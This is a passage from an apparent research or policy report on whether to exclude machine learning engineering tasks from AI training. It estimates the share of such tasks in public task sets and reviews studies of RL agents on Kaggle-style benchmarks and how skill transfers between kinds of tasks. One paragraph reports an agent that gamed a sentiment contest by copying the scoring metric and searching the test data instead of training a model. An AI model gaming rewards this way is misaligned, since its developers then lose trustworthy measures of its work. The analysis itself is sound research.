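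None of these distinctions can be used to decide which training tasks to exclude. An agent in a Kaggle environment works toward a fixed goal, which puts it on the second of Huxiu's levels, but the skill it learns there is useful on every level above. The level the finished model reaches depends on the goals, permissions and supervision that a company later gives it. An entirely routine task can therefore belong in the excluded class. The boundary between routine development and self-improvement is better suited to limits on use, such as Anthropic's 14-day hold.

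### Counts from public task sets

Companies disclose little about their training mixes, so any estimate of how much a subject rule would remove has to rely on public task sets. These probably resemble the training tasks reasonably well. SWE-Marathon's lead author, Desai, works at Abundant AI, which builds reinforcement learning environments for frontier labs. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, runs on software called Harbor, which *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes as a framework for tuning agents as well as evaluating them.

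The strict count in the next table includes only tasks that clearly concern machine learning systems. For the two sets built from code repositories, the wide count also includes tasks involving the data and plotting tools that machine learning engineers rely on. For the other sets, it also includes the doubtful cases.

| Task set | Strict count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 229 of 2,294 (10%) | 545 (24%) |
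| SWE-Gym, successful rollouts | 95 of 491 (19%) | 259 (53%) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, judged by task names | about 12 of 74 (16%) | about 18 (24%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 5 of 20 (25%) | 6 (30%) |

SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real bugs, takes its tasks from 12 Python projects, of which only scikit-learn is a machine learning library. A broader count would also include matplotlib and seaborn, which draw charts, and xarray, which handles large tables of numbers. More than a third of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites.

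SWE-Gym has the same format but is meant for training. The figures above count rollouts because Pan and colleagues give exact numbers by project only for the 491 successful rollouts they trained their agents on. All the rollouts in the strict count come from MONAI. The wide count adds those from DVC, which tracks datasets and experiments; Hydra, which manages experiment settings; the data tools pandas, dask and modin; and the charting library bokeh.

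The pandas project supplied nearly a third of the tasks but only 14 percent of the successful rollouts, so counting rollouts understates its share. If the other projects were all equally hard, MONAI would make up about 15 percent of the tasks, and the wide count would come to just over 60 percent. The dataset card for SWE-Gym Raw, a larger collection that the same researchers published without working sandboxes, allows a rough check. Two of the collection's twelve largest projects are machine learning libraries, MONAI and Ivy (which converts code between frameworks), and they hold about 16 percent of the issues in those twelve.

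So a subject rule would remove roughly a tenth to a quarter of such tasks if the developer read it narrowly, and up to well over half if the developer read it broadly. The tasks lost under the narrow reading would be easy to make up for. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of human work setting up their 2,438 tasks, and at that rate replacing 15 percent of them would take about 30 hours. They also found that their agents kept improving as they added rollouts, up to all 491, and that the computing budget for producing rollouts limited them more than the number of tasks did, so a developer could instead run more attempts on the remaining tasks. The broad reading would do more damage, because an agent that has never practiced on pandas will be worse at a great deal of office work.

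*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists 75 tasks, one of which is a trivial "hello-world" check. Judging by their names, some are almost certainly machine learning engineering tasks, such as "jax-speedrun-gpu," "pretrain-shard-corruption" and "sglang-qwen-burst." JAX is a machine learning framework, and SGLang is software for running language models such as Qwen. The set was still changing when Shaw published it in July 2026, and Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0.

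An activity test would remove 10 percent of the SWE-Marathon benchmark, while a subject test would remove 25 percent. SWE-Marathon classifies five tasks as machine learning engineering: tuning a small Llama model to follow instructions, training a GPT model that fits into 32 megabytes, moving a robotics model from one framework to another, rebuilding an evaluation framework for text embeddings, and writing a GPU kernel for part of the protein model AlphaFold 3. Only the Llama and GPT tasks have the agent train a model, so only those two meet the activity test.

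### Why a keyword filter is unreliable

Searching for words such as "training," "model" or "neural" would be an unreliable way to sort thousands of environments, as the task names in Terminal-Bench 3.0 show. "Embedding-drift-monitor" probably deals with embeddings in the machine learning sense, the lists of numbers that represent words or images inside a model, while "takens-embedding-lean" appears to be about a theorem on dynamical systems and the proof checker Lean. The "glm" in "lake-temp-glm" could mean a kind of statistical regression, a program that simulates lakes, or a family of Chinese language models. "Vpp-loss-divergence" contains none of the obvious keywords, yet it probably concerns a large training run whose error has started to grow. "Kernel" can mean a GPU program, the core of an operating system, or a technique in statistics.

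Searching the full instructions for machine learning terms would help, but it would still misclassify some tasks. A generated task may describe its user as a machine learning engineer preparing training data but require only some file handling, and a filter would remove it because of the job title. The search could also miss a task to predict which customers will cancel their subscriptions, because the instructions can omit every technical term and leave the agent to choose and train a model.

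Domain labels on task sets are also an unreliable way to identify machine learning engineering. Romero Calvo and colleagues describe roughly 16 categories in Terminal-Bench 3.0, with machine learning, data science, and hardware and kernel work listed separately. A rule that dropped only the machine learning category could leave in a customer prediction task listed under data science. In SWE-Marathon, the AlphaFold kernel counts as machine learning, while a kernel that the agent schedules by hand for a custom processor falls under algorithms and optimization. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes a 34-task benchmark whose categories include AI research, performance engineering, and scientific computing. One example task, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, would ordinarily involve training a model, whichever category it is in.

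Nobody chose these labels with an exclusion rule in mind. If a label decided whether a supplier could sell an environment to a large developer, suppliers would have a reason to call a forecasting task "business analytics," so an outside auditor could not accept the labels without checking them.

Long tasks are also hard to classify because they mix subjects. Attempts at SWE-Marathon's tasks average 27 million tokens, and Desai and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours per task. A project of that size can include some machine learning, such as a fraud detector inside a payments service. Removing the whole project discards weeks' worth of practice on everything else, but keeping it lets the agent practice on the fraud detector. The developer could also keep the project but leave the text that the model wrote for the fraud detector out of the weight update, as training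 algorithms already do with the sandbox's output. Someone would then have to mark where that work begins and ends in every rollout.

A better filter would examine the instruction and the scoring program together to determine what an agent must do to earn the reward. A language model could do most of this reading. Suppose it sorts 10,000 environments, 1,500 of which should be excluded, and classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would wrongly remove 425 environments and miss 75 that should be excluded. Zhou and colleagues used only 848 tasks in their machine learning training, so 75 well-made ones could still teach a model something. People would therefore need to check the doubtful cases by hand.

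## What training on machine learning engineering tasks adds

Several research groups have trained small open models on machine learning engineering tasks and then tested them on tasks not used in the training. In the two most informative studies, the reinforcement learning part of the training raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite by between 5 and 14 percentage points. Reinforcement learning and imitation of worked examples together raised it by as much as 35 points. These figures compare each model before and after training. A developer that excluded these tasks would probably lose less than that, because it would spend the freed computing time on other tasks, some of which would also teach part of the skill.

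### The cost of slow feedback

Slow tasks take up machine time and also distort what the model learns. To avoid leaving machines idle, many training systems run attempts in parallel and update the weights with whichever have finished. Quick attempts finish more often, so they influence the weights more.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, worked out the size of this bias and a correction for it. Suppose the model writes program $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the program takes $\Delta t_x$ seconds to run. In a period of $T$ seconds, the system collects roughly $p(x)T/\Delta t_x$ finished attempts with that program. If the model is equally likely to write a one-second program and a 100-second program, the fast one counts for 100 times as much. The correction multiplies each update by the program's running time. If $A_x$ is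 the program's advantage, its total weight in the updates becomes

$$\frac{p(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x} \times \Delta t_x \times A_x = p(x)\,T\,A_x,$$

and the running time cancels out. One of their tasks was to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit had succeeded. Uncorrected training settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower random forest scored 0.65. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report that the correction improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85 percent.

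The correction removes the bias but doesn't reduce the waiting. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the waiting by using much smaller datasets. The 60 Kaggle contests they started from have about 4.1 million data samples each on average, and processing those samples takes most of the running time. Cutting down the original datasets would have changed the test sets and made the human scores that the medals are based on meaningless, so the researchers had language models write new training tasks with the tiny datasets described earlier.

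The researchers made 100 updates with a batch size of 16 and four rollouts per task, each up to 20 steps long. If a batch means 16 tasks and every rollout runs code at all 20 steps, the training run needs 128,000 executions. These would take about 21 days of machine time at 14 seconds each, the average for the new tasks, and about 290 days at 196 seconds each, the average for the original contests. A large AI company could spread either load over many machines, so slow feedback probably holds back academic groups more than the developers an exclusion rule would target.

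### Practice on tiny synthetic tasks

Language models in four roles produced the new tasks. The first extracted the structure of a real contest, such as the type of data and the number of categories, and applied it to a new subject with some added difficulty. The second wrote a program that generated data according to a hidden rule, and ran several baseline methods on the data to set the medal thresholds. The third wrote the scoring program, and the fourth wrote the instructions. For example, the models turned a contest to identify animals in photographs into a task to classify road damage in 147 synthetic images, blurred as if taken by a camera on a moving vehicle.

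Of 1,200 draft tasks, 912 passed the automatic checks, and the researchers kept 64 of those for validation, which left 848 for training. The tasks appear to measure real skill despite their size. On a sample of 64 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 93 percent of its comparisons with three weaker models, while GPT-4o-mini won 26 percent of its comparisons.

The reward is the milestone scheme from the earlier example of four rollouts:

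$$r = 0.1f + 0.3v + 0.1m + 0.2b + 0.2s + 0.1g.$$

Here $f$ is the share of steps in the required format. Each other term is 1 if the attempt reaches its milestone and 0 otherwise. The milestones are, in order, a valid submission ($v$) and the median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds.

Rewarding intermediate milestones was essential. When the researchers rewarded only the format and a gold medal, each of the three models won the same number of medals as before training. Including machine learning tasks in training therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, and a developer who scores them badly may lose little by excluding them.

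For the main test, Zhou and colleagues used the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, none of which had served as a starting point for the synthetic tasks. They ran the models in ReAct, the scaffold they had used in training, which lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Each contest is worth 4.5 percentage points, so the smallest model's rise from 13.6 to 22.7 percent means it won five medals instead of three.

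| Model | Before training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 medals (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 (18.2%) | 4 (18.2%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) | 6 (27.3%) |

In the imitation runs, the models learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original contests. This added no medals at the two smaller sizes. For the 30B model, the paper gives two conflicting medal rates, 13.6 percent in the text and 22.7 percent in the results table. The higher figure is probably right, since the bronze, silver and gold counts add up to it. If so, reinforcement learning beat imitation by one medal at that size.

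Gains of one to three medals could partly be luck. Each figure seems to come from a single run, and the 30B model gained nothing in one of the other scaffolds. *MLExpert* tested its starting model on the same 22 contests three times, and the reported standard error implies that the medal count varied by about two from run to run. Still, all three models that Zhou and colleagues trained improved, and they also beat the median human competitor in more contests. Each model did so in four contests before training. Afterwards, the 8B and 14B models did so in six and the 30B model in eight.

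Some of the improvement came from producing valid submissions more often. The 30B model failed to produce one in seven of the 22 contests before training and in none afterwards. Other long tasks can also teach a model to deliver a file in the right format, so excluding machine learning engineering tasks might lose little of this part of the improvement.

During training, the model's code could run for only 90 seconds at a time, while the test allowed four hours. Training on tiny datasets evidently improved the model's performance on full-sized ones. An exclusion rule that exempted tasks that are small or use little compute, on the theory that they are irrelevant to serious research, would still allow this method.

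### Practiced tasks and new ones

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on 12 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench. After training, it scored better on eight of them than Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did in a specialized scaffold. On average across all 12, it did 22 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Their training method also gave partial credit. A program that failed completely received −10. A separate, frozen copy of the model inserted print statements into each program, such as one reporting that the data had loaded, and each statement that appeared in the output added 0.1. A program that crashed late therefore scored slightly higher than one that crashed immediately. A valid submission received its actual score, generally between −1 and 1, so a program could never score higher by collecting print statements than by solving the task. The conference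 version reports that partial credit improved the best solutions by 22 percent.

But the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each contest and tested it on that same contest. The same program supplied both the rewards and the final scores, and the published result is the best of 128 attempts. They also chose contests in which the untrained model could already produce a valid submission. The 2025 version of the paper leaves training one agent on several tasks, and testing it on new ones, to future work. So the study shows that someone with a particular problem can train a small model to solve it in one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. It provides almost no evidence of how much a model would gain in general from including such tasks in its training.

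An agent can practice on a machine learning task without doing any machine learning. One contest required the agent to pick out the phrase that conveyed a tweet's sentiment. In an early experiment, the agent learned to copy the contest's similarity measure into its program and search the test tweets directly, without training a model.

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of general skill because it trained a 7B model on nine tasks and tested it on ten others. The model first learned to imitate 10,000 recorded attempts by an agent running GPT-4o-mini. For reinforcement learning, the researchers took situations from the middle of those attempts and had the model choose only the next action, which avoided running a whole attempt for each reward. An edit that ran successfully earned a reward equal to the change in score divided by the gap between the starting score and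 the best human score. For example, if the starting accuracy is 0.60 and the best human accuracy is 0.90, an edit that raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 earns about 0.17. An action that caused an error earned −1.

After imitation alone, the model barely improved on the starting programs of the ten new tasks. Reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks raised the average improvement to about 3, 6 and 16 percent, respectively. Training on whole attempts, from the same starting point, reached only 3 percent. But Zhou and colleagues got good results from whole attempts once their tasks ran quickly, so the poor result here may be due more to slow feedback than to a flaw in the method.

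Two of the ten tasks, one on recognizing whales and one on cleaning up images, account for nearly four fifths of the 16 percent average improvement. On the other eight, the average improvement was about 4 percent. Even so, training on nine tasks was enough to produce a measurable gain on new ones. The hypothetical language-model filter described earlier missed 75 machine learning environments out of 1,500, which is more than eight times as many as those nine.

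### Larger training runs

Two Chinese projects reported much larger gains in 2026. Both started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model, and removed contests that overlap with MLE-bench from their training data.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a collection of 5,758 tasks, most of them generated from Kaggle datasets and contests. The developers trained a model to imitate 26,259 worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The training covered four operations: drafting a solution, improving it, debugging it and combining two solutions. A search program applied the same operations during the test. With that program unchanged, training raised the average medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.4 to 60.6 percent. The same approach raised an older 30B model's rate from 34.9 to 53.0 percent. Each figure is an average of three runs, so luck is much less likely to explain these gains than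 the gains of one to three medals above. However, the results combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the gain would be lost if these tasks were excluded only from reinforcement learning.

*MLExpert* separates the stages, which makes it the most useful study for this question:

| Stage of training | Medal rate afterwards | Gain in points | Under a rule that covers only reinforcement learning |
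|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9% | – | – |
| Imitation of general coding and tool use | 47.0% | 9.1 | Stays |
| Imitation of machine learning and science work | 62.1% | 15.1 | Stays |
| Reinforcement learning on machine learning tasks | 72.7% | 10.6 | Goes |

On these numbers, a narrow rule that excluded machine learning tasks only from reinforcement learning would lose about 30 percent of the total gain. A rule that also excluded machine learning examples from supervised tuning would lose about 74 percent. The remaining quarter came from general agentic examples, which both rules would allow. These shares depend on the order of the stages, since reinforcement learning might have added more if the model had not already learned so much from supervised tuning.

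Imitation worked far better in *MLExpert* than it did for Zhou and colleagues, probably in part because *MLExpert* used 636 recorded attempts by stronger models instead of 60. *MLExpert* also cut off the ends of attempts in which the stronger model's results got worse after a good solution. A developer who complied with a narrow rule could do the same.

The reinforcement learning stage also depended on a method suited to slow feedback. The system assigned a reward each time an experiment finished, rather than at the end of a whole attempt, and applied it to all the decisions since the previous result. The reward ranged from −1 for a crash caused by the model to about 2 for gold, plus 0.2 if the score had improved or minus 0.2 if it had worsened. The training hardware spent 39 percent of its time waiting for data, compared with 88 percent under GRPO, the standard algorithm. GRPO also produced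 a worse agent. Its score fell from the same starting point of 62.1 percent to 56.1 percent, although the runs varied enough that this may not be a true decline.

Methods for training agents on these tasks are still improving. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) presents an algorithm that takes running time into account as well as the score. With a 4B model on 22 MLE-bench tasks, it did 19.2 percent better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On a separate task, training a small language model to a target in less time, the improvement was 85.7 percent. Both methods trained on machine learning tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure what agents would lose if those tasks were excluded. It does suggest that agents will learn more from the same tasks as the algorithms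 improve, and so would lose more without them.

### From small models to frontier models

Nobody has published this experiment on a frontier model, and the results from small models are mixed. The gains did not shrink as the starting models got better. Zhou and colleagues saw the largest improvement in their largest model, and the two 2026 projects started from stronger models and improved them even more. But those projects also had better methods and more data, and all of these models are small by current standards.

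Frontier models also have less room to improve on this benchmark. In *MLExpert*'s own scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 17 of the 22 contests (77.3 percent), so training could add at most five more. A frontier model would probably gain fewer points than a small one, partly because of this ceiling. The training might matter more on longer and harder work.

The trained 35B model scored 72.7 percent, the same as Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Very large models may pick up most of the skill from general training, in which case an exclusion rule would reduce it only slightly, or their developers may already include many machine learning tasks, so that removing them would reduce it a lot. The scores are consistent with either explanation. Alibaba may also have already trained its small Qwen models on such tasks, which would make the "before" scores too high and the measured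 gains too low.

Part of the gain in *MLExpert* came from copying stronger models, including GLM-5.2. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so it has to rely more on the model's own practice or on human examples. For that developer, the share of the gain that depends on reinforcement learning could well be higher than 30 percent.

*MLExpert* also offers some evidence on whether skill at Kaggle-style tasks matters for frontier research. In one test, the model had to write a better scaffold for a small, fixed OpenAI model that solves problems from a mathematics contest. On problems from other years, the small model answered 23.3 percent correctly with the starting model's scaffold, 38.1 percent with the one written after imitation, and 43.7 percent with the one written after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning again supplied about a quarter of the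 gain. In another test, the model had to improve one component of an existing research program, in 12 fields. The average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.39 on a task about how a language model fills in masked text, but only from 0.44 to 0.46 on one about compressing a trained model's weights.

These results weaken the argument that the sales forecasts and medical classifiers can stay in the training mix because they are irrelevant to AI development. But the results don't come close to showing that practice on such tasks speeds up a frontier company's research. Medal rates and benchmark scores don't convert into the labor multiplier that determines the pace of progress, and none of these tests involved training a model at close to frontier scale.

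It would help to know how much of this training frontier models already receive. The academic projects publish such details. *AceGRPO* (2026), for instance, lists 134 contests and 400 training steps, with eight attempts at each of eight tasks per step, or 25,600 attempts in total. Neither NVIDIA's report on Nemotron nor OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, both discussed earlier, gives a comparable figure. Zhou and colleagues work at Meta but trained Alibaba's models, so their paper doesn't show whether Meta gives its own models the same training.

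## How much skill transfers from other software and agentic training

A developer that excludes machine learning engineering tasks still trains its model on thousands of other tasks, such as fixing bugs, configuring servers and reconciling spreadsheets. Some of what the model learns from them will also help it debug a training pipeline or tune a classifier.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how much of the machine learning engineering skill a model picks up from other software and agentic training. It compares three scores on the same held-out machine learning tasks: the base model's score, its score after reinforcement learning on the full mix, and its score after reinforcement learning under the exclusion rule.

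$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{exclusion}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose a base model has a medal rate of 40 percent. The full mix raises it to 70 percent, and a mix without machine learning tasks raises it to 55 percent. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 15/30, or 0.5, so the rule eliminates half of the gain. A ratio near 1 would mean the rule hardly matters. The ratio could exceed 1 if the developer's machine learning tasks were badly scored and the replacements taught more. It would be negative if the other training made the model worse at machine learning.

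The ratio doesn't show how large the gain was. If the three scores were 70, 74 and 71 percent, the ratio would be only 0.25, yet the rule would lower the model's score by just three points. Anyone judging a rule therefore also needs to know the gap between the two trained models' scores. The ratio also applies only to one model, one training mix and one test. The same model could have a high ratio for moving code between frameworks and a low one for Kaggle contests.

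The ratio is also hard to measure precisely, because errors in all three scores feed into it. If each score in the first example had a standard error of 3 points, the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.26 to 0.74. Reaching that standard error would take roughly four passes through MLE-bench's 75 contests for each model. The extra passes would reduce only the error from chance in testing, and two training runs on identical tasks can also produce models of different quality.

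### The experiment that would measure it

A controlled experiment would train two copies of one base model with the same algorithm, number of rollouts and computing budget. One copy would train on the full mix of tasks. The other would train on the mix without its machine learning environments and with more of everything else, since a real developer would use the freed compute for other training. Researchers would repeat the training several times and give both copies the same machine learning tests in the same scaffold. They would also test both on ordinary programming, to check that the second copy had not simply learned less overall. A third copy, trained without the machine learning tasks or any replacement for them, would show how much the extra practice on other tasks had compensated for their absence.

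Nobody appears to have published an experiment that leaves machine learning engineering tasks out of an agent's reinforcement learning and then measures its skill at them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) has a related design, training an agent in one text-based environment at a time and testing it in the others. An exclusion rule does nearly the reverse, since it removes one kind of practice and keeps the rest. Anthropic has left cybersecurity tasks out of training, but cybersecurity is a different skill from machine learning engineering.

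An academic group could run the experiment with a small model and Kaggle-style tests. Tests closer to frontier research need much more compute. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models to find an optimizer that trains a small language model faster. A single attempt could use eight H200 GPUs for eight days, or 1,536 GPU-hours, and the company was still not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would work in real model training.

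The closest available figure to a measured transfer ratio comes from the stage-by-stage results in *MLExpert*, where general coding and tool-use examples produced about a quarter of the total gain. This is not a transfer ratio in the sense above, because the model learned from those examples by imitation and the researchers then moved on to machine learning tasks. A developer under an exclusion rule would have spent the remaining effort on more general training, which could have produced well over a quarter of the gain. Two other agentic models of the same size, Ornith-1.5 and Nex-N2.5-mini, had medal rates of 39.4 and 47.0 percent in the same scaffold, compared with 37.9 percent for the model that *MLExpert* started from. This suggests that general agentic training doesn't improve a small model's results on these contests very much, although the paper doesn't list the tasks those two models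 trained on.

### Surge AI's 1,700 coding tasks

The most detailed evidence on transfer within software comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training tasks to AI developers. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, in one pass over 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to make a requested change to a real code repository. In the other 700, it had to produce something in a terminal, and a hidden program checked the result. The researchers used no imitation stage and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The run had 108 rounds of 16 tasks, with eight rollouts per task, for a total of about 13,800 rollouts.

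The reward on a repository task was

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all existing tests still pass}] \times \frac{\text{new checks passed}}{\text{new checks in total}}.$$

An agent that met 3 of 12 requirements received a reward of 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke even one existing test received 0. Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If only full solutions count and a model solves a task in 10 percent of its attempts, all eight rollouts get the same reward 43 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from them.

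The researchers then tested the model on six benchmarks, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in repositories | 439 of 731 (60.1%) | 474 of 731 (64.8%) | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Adding original features | 35 of 113 (31.0%) | 49 of 113 (43.4%) | −0.2 to 24.4 |
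| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 60 of 89 (67.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line work | 1 of 74 (1.4%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0 of 66 (0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting many hours | 1 of 20 (5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The intervals are wide, and three of them include zero. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is four tasks. The pooled improvement across the benchmarks, counting the two overlapping Terminal-Bench versions once, is about 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11, so it is very unlikely to be chance variation in testing. But there was only one training run, and Surge has a commercial reason to report that a modest number of expert-written tasks teaches skills that carry over. However, the researchers decided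 in advance which version of the model they would test, and they reported every benchmark they tried. On DeepSWE, they used a published starting score that was higher than their own measurement, which made the gain look smaller.

The researchers read pairs of attempts at tasks that the model had failed before training and passed afterwards, and they describe four changes in its working habits.

The trained model carried out the whole specification. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. It also tested the cases the instructions called for, while the original model tested only those its own code was built to handle. On a task about default values in functions, for example, the original model tested only unnamed functions, although the specification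 also covered named ones.

The trained model preserved things that already worked. The original model, by contrast, when asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, succeeded partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep. The trained model also created its own tests when it had nothing to check an answer against. Asked to write a decompressor for the Zstandard format, it first wrote a compressor so that it could generate test files and check whether they were unchanged after being compressed and decompressed.

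These habits would also be useful in machine learning engineering. An agent that judges a classifier on data it also trained on relies on a bad check, as the original model did when it tested only the cases it had built for. But the researchers looked only at newly solved tasks, so they could have missed bad habits the training introduced. They conclude more broadly that the model mostly had the necessary knowledge already and learned to finish the job. In support of this, the original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature.

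### How the machine learning items fared

Mehta and colleagues don't say how many of their 1,700 training tasks concerned machine learning. If their collection resembled the public task sets, where a narrow subject rule would remove a tenth to a quarter of the tasks, the number would be roughly 170 to 425. The study therefore shows how far coding practice carries over to other coding tests, but not how far practice without machine learning carries over to machine learning.

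The Surge paper also doesn't break down the test scores by subject. One SWE-Marathon task required an A100 GPU that the researchers didn't have, so they counted it as a failure for both models. It was almost certainly the port of a robotics model, one of the benchmark's five machine learning tasks, because Desai and colleagues time that task on an A100 and specify an H100 for the AlphaFold kernel and the small GPT model. That left four machine learning tasks that either model could have passed. The only SWE-Marathon success the Surge paper describes is the Zstandard decompressor, which involves no machine learning, so anywhere from none to all of the trained model's other four successes could be machine learning tasks.

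A breakdown for Terminal-Bench 3 would not help much either. About 12 of its 74 tasks concern machine learning, judging by their names, and a model that passes 12 percent of all tasks would probably pass only one or two of those 12.

Desai and colleagues sorted 526 failed attempts at SWE-Marathon tasks by cause, and 106 of these were attempts at machine learning tasks (the robotics port, the AlphaFold kernel or the GPT model). In 56 of the 106, the agent submitted code that was broken or wrong, and in 22 it ran out of time. Of all 526 failures, 524 showed some weakness in how the agent had checked its work. Claude Opus 4.7 failed all ten of its attempts at the robotics port, usually because it could not finish a compatible version of the original model. Better general programming would probably fix many of these failures, so the transfer ratio for such tasks could be high. However, only the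 GPT task requires the agent to train a model, and it accounts for six of the 106 failures.

Kaggle contests also seem to require choosing a good next experiment, over and over. That is not one of the habits in the Surge study, and practice at fixing bugs may not teach it. *MLExpert* compares how its model did, before and after reinforcement learning, in a contest to identify birds from sound recordings. The two versions' first solutions scored about the same, 0.60 and 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The version without reinforcement learning ended at 0.88, while the other reached 0.964 by trying several kinds of model and then adjusting the training schedule. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it proves little on its own.

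Surge's results may also depend on its starting model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) presents it as a model for long software projects. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot also announced that the model did 31.5 percent better than its predecessor on the Lite version of MLS-Bench. That benchmark, introduced in *MLS-Bench* (2026), has 140 tasks in which an agent tries to devise better machine learning methods. Moonshot evidently tracks this skill and may have trained the model for it. If so, any machine learning tasks the model newly solved after Surge's training could be due to better working habits that let it use this earlier training. A model without it might gain less from the same 1,700 tasks.

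Coding practice doesn't always transfer this well, even to similar tests. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a different model on about 4,000 public coding and terminal tasks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 1.4 points, from 38.8 to 40.2 percent, compared with 14.6 points in Surge's study. Training stopped when the computing budget ran out, so a longer run might have done better. Still, the transfer ratio seems to depend heavily on the quality of the tasks that remain after an exclusion. A company that can pay for expert-written tasks and careful scoring would probably lose less of the skill than one relying on public data.

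### From office work to software

Training can also transfer between subjects that have less in common than bug fixing and machine learning. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Surge study, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving things such as spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. Some of the work took place in a terminal, but none of the tasks was software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. That gain is probably real, since the benchmark has 731 tasks and the margin of error on the gain is about 4 points either way. The rise on Terminal-Bench 2, from 44.9 to 47.7 percent, amounts to only two or three more tasks solved.

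The model also worked differently on software. It ran a formal test in 73 percent of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 38 percent. It added an average of 112 lines of code per attempt, down from 416, and spent less effort rereading material.

The gain was smaller on tests less like the training tasks. It was 17.5 points on office tasks held back from training, 9.6 points on Toolathlon, a test of tool use that shares some tools with the training set, and 5.8 and 2.8 points on the two software tests. The tests differ in difficulty, so these figures don't give a precise rate of decline. The pattern suggests that training on ordinary programming should improve machine learning engineering more than training on office work does, because the tools and code are more similar.

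Reinforcement learning produced only part of the 5.8 points. The original model rarely solved the office tasks even in four attempts, so it first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. Kimi K2.6 is good at programming and may have passed on some of its working style. The reward also gave a low-scoring attempt up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally, so the model may have improved partly by giving up less often. A second and third pass over the same tasks made the results worse, so a developer replacing excluded tasks would need new ones rather than more passes over the remaining tasks.

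Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* that the skills transfer because long tasks in any field require an agent to choose sensible subgoals, keep track of what it has learned, remember the original aim and check that each part is finished. One office task they mapped had 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep. Practice at managing such a structure could help with a code repository or a long series of training runs. The researchers call this causal link a hypothesis because they didn't compare long tasks with short ones.

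Other researchers have found that imitation alone can transfer skill between more closely related tasks. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), training on examples of terminal work raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench from 5.8 to 13.0 percent, although the examples were not designed for that benchmark. None of these studies tested transfer from general agentic work to machine learning engineering.

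### New ability or better odds

How much skill transfers is uncertain partly because researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does. It might give a model new abilities, or it might make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In a 2025 paper cited by Mehta and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued that much of the improvement in single-attempt scores on reasoning tasks comes from the second effect.

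Giving a model many attempts can distinguish the two. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

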